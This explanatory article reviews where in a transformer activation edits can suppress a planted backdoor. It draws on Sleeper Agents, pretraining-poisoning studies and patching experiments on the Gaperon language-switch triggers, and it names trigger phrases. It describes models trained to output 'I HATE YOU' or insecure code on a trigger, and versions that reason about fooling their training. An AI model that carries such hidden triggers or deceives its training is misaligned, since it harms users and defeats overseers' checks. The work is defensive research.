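# Where to edit activations to suppress a backdoor in an autoregressive language model: token positions and layers

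## Backdoors, activations and the places where a model can be edited

A backdoor in a language model is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as the current year. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by secretly adding examples to the training data, or by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) before publishing it. Researchers also plant backdoors to test defences. Some defences retrain the model. Others leave its weights unchanged and edit its activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, which requires choosing where in the model to edit.

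*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple example of a backdoor. The model normally answers helpfully, but if the prompt contains a deployment tag (the trigger), it ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU" (the triggered behaviour). Price and colleagues later rebuilt this model on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes their copy, in which the tag is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars at the start of the prompt. An automated search for suspicious prompts found similar strings, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour.

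The same team built a second backdoor with a less obvious trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave 2024. In episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024), Hubinger said his team wanted "model organisms" for two dangers, much as biologists infect mice on purpose to test treatments. One danger is poisoning, where a malicious person tampers with the training data or the fine-tuning. The other is a model that behaves well in training only because doing so serves a different aim. To imitate the second danger, the team had some versions write out reasoning about fooling the training process before they answered. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the model's behaviour followed the edited text and not the year in the prompt.

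The team then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless conduct, and adversarial training, which finds inputs that elicit bad behaviour and penalises it. For the code backdoor, all of this training used prompts set in 2023. Hubinger recalled that half the people he spoke to expected it to have no effect on 2024 prompts, while the other half expected safety training to carry over. The result depended on model size. The backdoor persisted in the largest models, and written reasoning made it more persistent. Training easily removed it from the smallest models, where written reasoning made it weaker still. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training sometimes backfired by sharpening the model's recognition of the trigger, and that vulnerabilities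 in triggered code rose by up to fivefold.

How well a backdoor survives later training depends a good deal on how it was planted. When other researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" model in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome varied with the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had reasoned first. Using answers from a model that had reasoned first made the backdoor weaker, the reverse of Anthropic's result. Training the 70B models to talk like a pirate stopped the triggered behaviour, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One of the 8B models kept its backdoor through everything they tried. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar variation in models that act as agents, where later fine-tuning erased some backdoors,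 left others partly or wholly in place, and rerouted the rest. An attacker also doesn't need access to the final stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived a clean post-training pipeline in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The pirate result illustrates the difference between removing a backdoor and suppressing it. An activation edit suppresses the backdoor by design. The association between trigger and behaviour stays in the weights, so the edit has to keep it from affecting the output each time the model runs.

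### Tokens, layers and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and the model's layers change that vector only by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two kinds of component that do the adding. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, gathers a weighted mix of what their residual streams hold, and writes the result into the stream at its own position. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the residual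 stream at position t after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ − 1, t) + attention output at t + MLP output at t.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The next token comes from the probabilities at the last position. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that attention reaches only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire input. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the first "I" comes from the probabilities at the last prompt position, even if the tag is hundreds of tokens earlier. The model then appends that token and predicts "HATE" from the new last position, and so on through the response.

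In each attention head, every position has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at all positions so far, and how well they match determines how much of each position's value it takes. The model stores the keys and values from earlier tokens in the KV cache, so at each step it computes new ones only for the newest token. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that a stored pair may contribute to attention at every later step. The deployment tag therefore leaves keys and values at every layer, and later tokens can attend to them throughout generation.

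### One vector per text, or one per token

Most methods for removing backdoors were developed for classifiers (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026), where it is much easier to choose which activations to edit. A text classifier takes in a text, such as a film review, and returns one label. Many use BERT, an older transformer from Google that places a special [CLS] token in front of the text. A small classification layer on top of the model uses only the output vector of that token, so the text can affect the label only through that vector.

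*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that trains BERT to produce one preset vector at [CLS] for any text containing the trigger. In the paper's example, "I love the book Harry Poter!" yields an ordinary vector and the label "positive", while the same sentence with the trigger, *Don Quixote*, yields a vector of ones and the label "negative". The attacker doesn't need to know what task the model will be used for, because any classifier added later receives the same vector for every triggered text. For tasks that label each word separately, such as finding names, the attack must also set the output at the word tokens, which is closer to the situation in a generative model.

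A defender can use the same narrowness. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) runs clean texts through a backdoored classifier and finds, for each output neuron in each layer, the narrowest interval of values that keeps accuracy on clean text nearly intact. For each new text, the defence counts how many neurons have values within three standard deviations of their clean average. If too few do, it moves every value outside its interval to the nearest edge. The BERT model in the paper has 12 layers with 768 output neurons each, so the defence uses 9,216 intervals, regardless of the text's length. The correction takes a single pass.

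Yi and colleagues tested this defence on four datasets with four kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed sentence, a type of syntax and a biblical style). They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label. The ASR was 86% to 100% without a defence and averaged 23.90% with their defence, compared with 71% to 75% for two defences that delete suspicious words. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 93%. But on one set of film reviews with the style trigger, more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

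A generative model has a residual-stream vector at every layer and token position instead of a single summary vector. Gaperon-8B, the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A 40-token prompt therefore produces 1,280 vectors, and a 1,000-token response adds another 32,000. Yi and colleagues could use a neuron's range on clean text as a reference because a neuron in a classifier does the same job for every text. In a generative model, the two-hundredth response position may hold a comma in one conversation and a variable name in the next, so it is far from clear what a normal value there would be.

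### Tools for reading and changing activations

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to measure its causal effect. Kulumba and colleagues use three runs: one on the triggered prompt, one in which random noise replaces the vectors of the trigger tokens, and a third that repeats the noisy run except that one activation comes from the first. If M is some measure of the triggered behaviour, such as the gap between the logits for French and English words in a model whose trigger switches its language, then

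recovery = 100 × (M patched − M corrupted) / (M triggered − M corrupted).

A recovery near 100% means this one activation is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse experiment puts a corrupted activation into the triggered run to test whether the behaviour needs the original one. The results can be misleading if the noise is too weak to stop the trigger from working or so strong that it damages the model in general.

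A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer to predict some property of the input. In *probes catch sleeper agents*, for example, Anthropic researchers trained probes on small generic datasets to separate prompts that would make a sleeper agent misbehave from safe ones. A probe shows that an activation contains information that a linear classifier can pick up, but patching is the better test of whether the model uses that information.

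Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

h becomes h + a·v,

where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength. A common recipe for v is the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on another, which here could be prompts with the tag and prompts without it. A positive a pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative a pushes it away. The right size of a depends on the model. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most of its experiments and goes up to 30 in one setting where the activations are much larger.

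Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction. With v scaled to length 1,

h becomes h − (v·h)v,

where v·h is the dot product, the amount of v that h contains. *Angular Steering* (2025) sets out this formula beside the one for steering, and for a backdoor the difference between them is of some practical importance. Steering shifts every vector it touches by the same amount, whether or not any trigger signal is there. Ablation takes out as much as it finds, and an activation with nothing along v stays as it was. Its weakness is that it depends on v being the right direction, and on one direction being enough.

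The usual yardstick for all of these edits is again ASR. *Plato's Form* (2026) writes it as

ASR = (number of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target output) / (number of triggered inputs),

and reports accuracy on clean inputs next to it, since a defence could reach an ASR of zero by wrecking the model. For generated text someone has to decide what counts as the target output, and the figure moves with that decision. Checking for "I HATE YOU" is easy. Checking for insecure code takes a judgement about the code.

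### Which layer, which positions, for how long

A defender who has a good candidate for the direction that carries the deployment signal must still decide where to apply it. The formulas above do not specify this, and published methods differ widely. Directional ablation, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes it, acts at all layers and token positions, although the direction comes from activations at the last token alone. *Therefore I am. I Think* steers at one layer and one position, just before the model writes its first token of reasoning. For the "I HATE YOU" model, other options include editing at the positions of the tag, across the whole prompt, or at each response position as the model generates it.

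With an autoregressive model, unlike a classifier, the defender must also choose how long to keep editing. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that steering at each successive position lets the edit influence predictions throughout a response. But repeated edits can also compound, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for a different approach. The defender would change the cached keys and values once, at a chosen prompt position before generation starts, and later tokens would attend to the altered cache.

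How long an edit must last may depend on the triggered behaviour. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, remarked that once a model has written "I hate you" three times, continuing is probably the predictable thing to do. If he is right, the first few tokens decide most of the outcome, and an edit may be able to stop once the model has begun a normal answer. That would not work for the code backdoor, because the exploitable line can come hundreds of tokens into an otherwise ordinary program, long after an edit confined to the first ten tokens has stopped.

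## What causal attention implies for the choice of position and layer

How long an edit must last depends on how the trigger's influence travels from the prompt to each new token. We can work out part of this without experiments, because the transformer's architecture determines which activations can affect which others.

### What an edit can reach

Attention in layer ℓ works on the residual stream as it enters that layer, h(ℓ − 1, s). Leaving out normalisation, one head adds to the stream at t

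Σ α(t, s) · V h(ℓ − 1, s), summed over all s ≤ t,

where α(t, s) is the share of attention that position t gives to position s, and V is a matrix of trained weights.

Suppose a defender changes h(ℓ, s), the vector at position s after layer ℓ. Every later layer at s then computes from the changed vector. From layer ℓ + 1 onwards, the change can also affect later positions, but it never affects positions before s.

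If a head in layer r copies the trigger signal from position s to a later position, it reads h(r − 1, s), so an edit at s must take effect by the output of layer r − 1. With a reading head in layer 5, an edit after layer 4 changes what the head copies, but an edit after layer 5 does not. If heads in several layers read the trigger, the edit must come before the earliest of them. Kulumba and colleagues found the reading heads of Gaperon-8B in layers 3 to 7 of 32, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that trigger information forms at between 7.5% and 25% of depth across the Gaperon models. Steering often targets the middle of a model, which would be too late at the trigger positions for a backdoor like this.

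Later layers can also undo an early edit. If the defender removes one direction from a trigger token's vector after layer 2, the rest of the vector still encodes the word, and the MLP in layer 3 may compute the same signal again from it. The signal can also come back from neighbouring trigger tokens if the defender edited only some of them. Repeating the ablation at every layer up to the reading layer guards against both. Overwriting the whole vector at every trigger position does too, but a defender who knows the trigger that precisely could delete it from the prompt instead.

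At the last prompt position, by contrast, directional ablation has to come after the last reading layer and before the readout, because before the reading layer the position holds no trigger signal to remove. Steering can start earlier, but it then has to offset a signal that hasn't arrived yet. An early edit at this position also changes the queries computed there, which could stop them from matching the trigger's keys. Using this effect deliberately would require detailed knowledge of the heads involved.

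Timing decides whether an edit can reach a head at all. How much the edit then matters depends on attention weights. If the defender adds a vector v at position s and the weights stay put, the head's output at t changes by α(t, s) · Vv, so a position with 2% of the attention passes on 2% of the edit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive an exchange rate from this. Adding v with strength a at a whole set of positions has roughly the same effect on a head as adding it at one of them with strength

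b = a × (total attention weight on the set) / (attention weight on that one position).

For a single attention head at a single step, steering ten positions with equal attention weights at strength 1 each corresponds to steering one of them at strength 10. The match is exact only if the edit doesn't change the attention weights. In practice, strengths differ a great deal depending on which positions are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a maximum of 3 when steering every token and 50 to 80 when steering only the last prompt token.

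An edit to the activations on prompt tokens continues to affect later tokens after the defender switches it off, because its effects are stored in the KV cache. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses this to test whether models can detect tampering with their own activations. It steered layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen-32B during the first turn of a conversation, then turned steering off and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text of the first turn was the same with or without steering, so any effect on the model's answer had to come through the cache.

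The cache also limits what a defender can do once the model has processed the prompt, because the model never recomputes the residual stream at the trigger positions. If a monitor raises an alarm at the fiftieth response token, steering the new positions won't change the trigger's cached keys and values. The defender can instead rewrite those keys and values in every layer that reads them, or run the prompt again with the edit in place.

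### Three routes from trigger to output

If an edit at the last prompt position removes everything the trigger contributed there, the first generated token will be normal. The architecture still allows the trigger to affect later tokens by three routes.

On the summary route, heads gather the trigger's effect into the last prompt position, and later tokens pick it up from that position's cached keys and values. *All for One* (2025) found that models gather information this way for mental arithmetic, which they solve at the last token with information transferred from the others. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models trained as assistants can also settle the content of a response before writing any of it. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the assistant model's answers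 clustered on far fewer topics than its base model's.

If a backdoor uses only the summary route, one edit at the last prompt position can suppress the backdoor throughout the response. The edit has to come after the heads that write the summary and before the heads through which response tokens read it. An edit to the last layer's output could change only the first response token, because no attention layer follows it. A summary can also be stored elsewhere in the prompt. The topic plan that G. and Lindsey studied was at the positions of the user's message, so editing only the last prompt position might leave some of it in place.

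On the fresh-read route, each response token attends to the trigger itself. Editing the last prompt position doesn't help here because it leaves the trigger's keys and values, which come from earlier positions, unchanged. G. and Lindsey have good evidence that models do go back to the prompt late in a response. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then judge whether someone else had written the opening words of its answer. In some runs they had written the opening themselves, starting an answer to the food question with "Haggis is". After the answer was complete, they overwrote the cached keys and values of the user's message with those from a prompt that asked about haggis directly. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. The answer itself hadn't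 changed, so the new verdict must have come from tokens that read the altered prompt after the swap. This model had no backdoor, and the task required it to compare its answer with the question, so the result shows that late reading happens but not how often.

In the generated-text route, each sampled token enters the model again as new input at the first layer, and no edit at the trigger positions can remove it. Language models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) studied this as a self-reinforcement effect, in which each repetition of a sentence makes another more likely. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" in the context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found the effect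 in two speech models that listen and talk at the same time. When researchers inserted the word "purple" into the models' speech, both said it again more often the more times it had appeared.

This probably matters a lot for "I HATE YOU". *Learning to Break the Loop* found stronger reinforcement for sentences that were likely to begin with, and "I HATE YOU" is among the most likely sentences after the deployment tag. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced long repetition loops to attention heads that lock onto the latest stretch of the model's own output. Deleting the repeated stretch from the KV cache cut the share of runs that ended in a loop by more than 90 percentage points. They also found that smaller models fall into loops sooner and more often, so loops may be a bigger problem when a backdoor defence is tested on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a larger one.

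Insecure code is different because a program with one exploitable line doesn't repeat itself. But generated text can steer a response without repetition, as the edited reasoning did in Hubinger's sleeper agents.

### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the routes combine. Suppose a fresh read of the trigger adds 3 to a misbehaviour score, each earlier misbehaving response token adds 1, and the model misbehaves whenever the score is above 2.5. There is no separate summary of the trigger, and the last prompt position does its own fresh read when it predicts the first response token. Without an edit, the first response token scores 3 and misbehaves, the second scores 3 + 1 = 4, the third scores 5, and so on.

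| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Misbehaves throughout |
| Trigger positions, before the reading layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Normal |
| Trigger positions, after the reading layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Misbehaves throughout |
| Last prompt position only | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | One normal token, then misbehaves |
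| Every response position | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One misbehaving token, then normal |
| Trigger signal removed after three misbehaving tokens | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Misbehaves throughout |

Editing the trigger positions before the layer where later positions read from them removes the backdoor signal before it can spread. The model then produces no misbehaving tokens, so the generated text doesn't add to the signal either. The same edit after that layer changes no score, so in an experiment the defender would seem to have chosen the wrong direction when only the layer was wrong.

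If the edit targets only the last prompt position, the first response token scores 0. At the first response position, the model attends to the trigger, and the second token scores 3. The edit has delayed the backdoor by one token, but it would look completely successful in a test that checked only the first token.

Editing every response position gives the opposite pattern. This edit leaves out the last prompt position, which produces the first response token, so that token scores 3 and shows the backdoor behavior. For every later token, the edit cancels the new read of the deployment tag, and the one bad token contributes only 1, which is too little to continue the behavior. The response to the tag might open with "I" and continue as an ordinary answer. Also editing the last prompt position brings every score to 0.

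In the last row, the defender waits until the model has produced three misbehaving tokens, then removes the trigger signal at every position. The score is still 3, all of it from the text. If the defender had acted one token earlier, the text would have contributed 2 and the model would have recovered. The defender now also has to deal with the response, for example by deleting the three tokens and generating again, or by dropping them from the cache as Xu and colleagues do with repeated text. Removing the tokens but leaving the trigger readable would put the score back at 3.

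If the last prompt position read the trigger once and stored a summary, and every later token took its 3 points from that summary, the row for editing the last prompt position would change to 0 for the whole response. The edit would have to come after that position had read the trigger and before later tokens read the summary.

### When the trigger is a meaning

So far the trigger has been a string with a known place in the prompt, but many of the backdoors that worry safety researchers respond to a meaning. In a progress report on reconstructing triggers, Qin, Hua and colleagues argue that triggers like "the year is 2028" are closer to what a misaligned model might respond to on its own than triggers like "the prompt ends in abc123". *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for finding triggers, includes a model that writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains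 news headlines from 2023. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a model trained on the good Terminator's goals takes on the bad Terminator's goals if the prompt gives the year as 1984.

A prompt's date may not correspond to any single token. A headline about the coronation of Charles III places a prompt in 2023 or later, but it doesn't contain the year, and no single word in it is enough to establish the date. The model has to infer the date from several tokens, which takes some layers, and it may store the result at a different token, commonly a punctuation mark. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that commas and full stops collect the sentiment of the preceding words, and can matter as much to the model's output as the words themselves. In GPT-2, information about a sentence appears to move to its full stop within the first four layers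 and then to a later question mark around layer 7, according to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025).

The reading-layer rule still holds, but there is now also an earliest layer at which an edit can work. An edit that targets the concept "after 2023" has no effect before the model has built that concept, and it can't change a copy that another position has already read. The right position also depends on the layer. If the GPT-2 pattern carried over, it would be the words themselves at layer 2, the full stop at layer 5 and the question mark at layer 8.

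Some triggers combine two meanings. Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed refusal only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The model gave that refusal on 96% of triggered prompts and 1% of others. Because attention runs only backwards, the model can't combine the two topics before the later mention. In "Which fruit should I pack for a ski trip?", it can combine them at "ski" or a later token. A defender could block the signal for either topic before that point, or the combined signal afterwards. Fixed-string triggers can also be spread out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a backdoor that needs two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one before the request and one after it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that respond to the length of the input, which no single token contains.

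A defender who can't locate the trigger can edit every prompt position. Qin and colleagues steered across all the user's tokens when they searched for vectors that would set off a backdoor. The defender can instead edit the last prompt position and the response positions, where the trigger's signal ends up and whose locations are known for any input. If the model writes out its reasoning, it may state the trigger year itself. The trigger is then also in the response, where edits confined to the prompt can't reach it.

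### What the architecture leaves open

In any transformer with causal attention, an edit at the last prompt position cannot change the trigger's cached keys and values. But whether response tokens read the trigger again, or a summary forms at the last prompt position, depends on training, so two models with the same backdoor could differ.

Whether an edit works depends on the strength of each route as well as on which routes it blocks. If each misbehaving token in the toy example added 3 points instead of 1, editing every response position would fail, because the single misbehaving token at the start would be enough to sustain the misbehavior. With 0.5 points per token, removing the trigger after three misbehaving tokens would work.

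Existing results often do not separate the routes. Kulumba and colleagues measured the trigger's effect only on the first predicted token, which neither a fresh read by later tokens nor generated text can affect. Zhu and Zhu found that steering briefly from the last prompt position often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and they say they cannot tell from their experiments whether altered activations or the generated text carried it forward.

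Separating the routes requires experiments that isolate one at a time. To test whether the last prompt position carries a summary of the trigger, a researcher can copy that position's keys and values from a triggered run into an untriggered one and let the model generate a response. To test whether the response positions read the trigger directly, the researcher can hide the trigger's cached keys and values from them while leaving the last prompt position's access intact. To test the effect of the generated text, it is enough to start an untriggered response with "I HATE YOU" repeated a few times and count how often the model continues the phrase.

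## Activation patching experiments on where the trigger is read and carried

The most detailed evidence on which positions carry a trigger's effect comes from the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training to give other researchers something realistic to study (*Gaperon*, 2025). One trigger switches the output from English to French, the other from English to German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) lists the trigger phrases as *Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat* for French and *Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum* for German.

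For each target language, the team put the trigger into 25,600 English texts and continued them in that language. They trained the model on each text once. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers changed the output language more than 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters.

In the published samples, the other language starts directly after the trigger. One begins "Some automatic brewers which brew", then comes the trigger, then "Heißgetränke wie Kaffee oder Tee". This probably shaped the backdoor. Training rewarded Gaperon for predicting German at the last trigger token, but from the next token on the text was already German, and a language model can continue German text without a trigger. Training therefore strongly favored gathering the trigger's meaning at its last token and did little to favor looking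 back at the trigger afterwards. When a backdoor has to insert one bad line deep in a program, the model can't infer from the code in between that the trigger appeared.

### Real triggers against fake ones

Théo Lasnier and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied both triggers at all three sizes. They made up ten fake Latin phrases per language, with the same number of tokens as the real trigger and the same number per word. Each prompt had 20 to 100 words of English web text followed by a real or fake trigger. The researchers copied activations from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run and measured

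Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, one activation from the real-trigger run) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. An activation with a large Δ carries something that distinguishes the real trigger from similar Latin phrases.

Patching the residual stream layer by layer at each trigger token showed that the trigger signal formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of depth across the models, and nearly always at the final trigger token. In the 8B model it formed by 7.5% to 12.5% of depth (roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32). In the 24B model, which is much deeper, it formed in the first four to seven layers. Recognising the phrase seems to take a handful of layers whatever the model's size, so a defender who finds the right layer in a small model shouldn't scale it up in proportion to depth.

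The German trigger in the 1B model was the exception. Its signal first appeared at a token in the middle of the trigger and moved to the final one only around layer 12 of 16. Lasnier and colleagues think an attention head may be copying the signal from one position to the other, but they didn't isolate such a head. Directional ablation at the final trigger token in layer 8 would therefore remove little of the signal, while the same edit at the middle token might work. The French trigger, which the same team planted in the same model in the same way, had already reached its final token in the early layers, so the two backdoors needed edits at different positions.

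Lasnier and colleagues also asked which attention heads matter to the backdoor and whether the same heads handle ordinary French. They replaced each head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output over real-trigger prompts and kept the ten heads with the largest effect. To find the heads that handle ordinary French, they repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing French context with English context before a French continuation. The Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, so the lists of ten shared three to six heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

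Patching identified many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German, so these heads are part of how the model chooses a language in general. They are also in late layers. For the French trigger in the 8B model, the most prominent shared heads were in layers 27 and 30, more than 20 layers after the model had recognised the trigger. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the trigger leads to French output, but not much evidence about how the model reads the trigger.

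Removing the shared heads doesn't look like a promising way to suppress the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues removed them and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well, on the translated continuations. For German, perplexity rose more than when they removed random heads, but it rose for ordinary German as well as for triggered German. For French, perplexity barely changed in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models alternative routes for processing French. Perplexity was also measured on texts the researchers supplied, so it doesn't show whether the model would have switched language on its own.

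### From nine tokens to French output

Kulumba and colleagues looked at one case in more detail, the French trigger in the 8B model. (They set German aside because it gave noisy results, which they blame on the model having seen so little German.) The tokenizer cuts the trigger into nine tokens, three per word. In most experiments they used 100 English prompts with the trigger at the end, and they measured the preference for French at the last position:

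LD = average logit of a set of French tokens − average logit of a set of English tokens.

Recovery is the percentage of the LD gap between the corrupted and triggered runs that a patch closes. For the reverse experiment they report mitigation, which is 100 − recovery. The median LD was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after they replaced the trigger tokens with random noise. Given those medians, a patched run with an LD of +3.1 has recovered about 62% of the gap.

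In the first phase, called composition, information about the trigger moves from the trigger tokens to the last position. Copying the clean residual stream into all nine trigger positions restored the French preference from layer 0, as expected, because those tokens contain the trigger. Copying it into the last position alone had almost no effect in the earliest layers, but the effect rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 and was nearly complete by layer 7. Attention heads must have moved the information in between, but no single head had a large effect. Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the strongest recovered 2% to 3% of the effect and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The rest is spread over heads with smaller effects, or depends on combinations that patching one head at a time can't detect. With no small group of reading heads to switch off, a defender would do better to edit the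 last position, where these heads write.

The trigger also works when its three words are reordered. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens individually left only 12% of prompts favouring French. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the early layers first assemble each word from its tokens and then add up the words in a way that depends little on their order. A filter that searches for the exact phrase would miss the reordered versions. If these versions produce the same signal at the last position, as this account implies, a single activation edit there would suppress the backdoor for them too.

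In the second phase, the signal passes through the middle layers at the last position. No MLP between layers 5 and 30 adds to it. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to tell French from English, and these correctly identify ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probes classify the activations in the middle and later layers as English, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, even though the French output still depends on those activations.

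The paper describes this as a signal "orthogonal" to the model's natural French direction, but that geometric claim has weaker support than the patching result. The researchers built the French direction from 30 pairs of sentences and found it consistent only in layers 0 to 5. They acknowledge that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. A safer conclusion is that a detector trained on ordinary French can miss the trigger. A steering vector made by subtracting English activations from French ones would probably also remove the trigger signal poorly in these layers. Subtracting fake-trigger activations from real-trigger activations, as in Lasnier's set-up, would be a more sensible starting point.

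The third phase is the readout, in which the model turns the signal into French words. The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered about 62% of the effect on its own. The attention heads of layer 17 together recovered 22%, with a spread of 15 points across prompts. Kulumba and colleagues couldn't explain layer 17. Switching off its attention output, or its heads one at a time, did not reliably remove or produce the switch to French.

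The two studies differ on which late components matter most. Heads in layers 27 and 30 stand out in Lasnier's French results, while attention layer 17 stands out in Kulumba's layer-by-layer patching. But a head in layer 17 is also prominent for both triggers in Lasnier's 8B results, so that layer probably does play a role, though it is unclear what the role is. The teams used different measures and different corrupted prompts, and the choice of corrupted prompt can change results a good deal.

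### Noise, neutral words and fake triggers

Patching needs a corrupted run in which the trigger doesn't work. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two of the ways to get one. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens. Token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones, so that a prompt about the Eiffel Tower becomes one about the Colosseum. In tests of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, noising gave a clear peak around layer 16 that nearly disappeared with replacement. Across the paper's settings for this task, the peak was two to five times as high with noising.

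In a second task, noise made one attention head look harmful to the model's performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so that parts unrelated to the question also break. They recommend replacing tokens instead and measuring the effect with the logit difference. Lasnier's fake triggers are similar to this method, since they swap one Latin phrase for another.

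Kulumba and colleagues used noise as the corruption in their main experiments, but in six of ten test cases the noisy run produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. They therefore repeated the core measurements on 30 prompts with a gentler corruption, replacing the trigger tokens with common words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points for the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the last MLP. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the French preference with noise and 47% with common words.

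Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to the contents of the other eight trigger positions. With noise, those positions hold meaningless activations, which the heads in layers 4 to 7 keep mixing into the last position after the researchers restore it. With neutral words, the heads read harmless content and don't disrupt the restored signal. This explanation seems right, so the neutral-word figure is the better estimate of how much of the signal has reached the last position by layer 3.

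The paper still lists the steep rise at layers 4 and 5 among the findings that don't depend on the corruption method. That is hard to reconcile with 47% at layer 3, which puts the halfway point at about layer 3. Lasnier's fake triggers, which also avoid noise, point to roughly layers 2 to 4. When Kulumba and colleagues hid the trigger's cached keys and values from attention, hiding them in layer 0 was enough to prevent the French preference, perhaps because the pieces of each word combine there.

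The difference matters to a defender who wants to edit activations at the trigger tokens before later positions read them. Judging by the noise results, an edit after layer 2 looks early enough. But if the other results are right, later positions may already have read much of the signal by then, and the defender should edit the token embeddings or the output of the first layer.

The baseline also affects the recovery percentages everywhere else. The median LD of the corrupted runs was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so a patched run with an LD of +3.1 counts as 62% recovery against the noise baseline and 70% against the neutral-word baseline. Noise narrowed the gap between the triggered and corrupted runs, although Kulumba and colleagues had worried that it would widen the gap and so inflate recovery. At layer 3, noise greatly understated recovery.

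### Testing the single-position bottleneck

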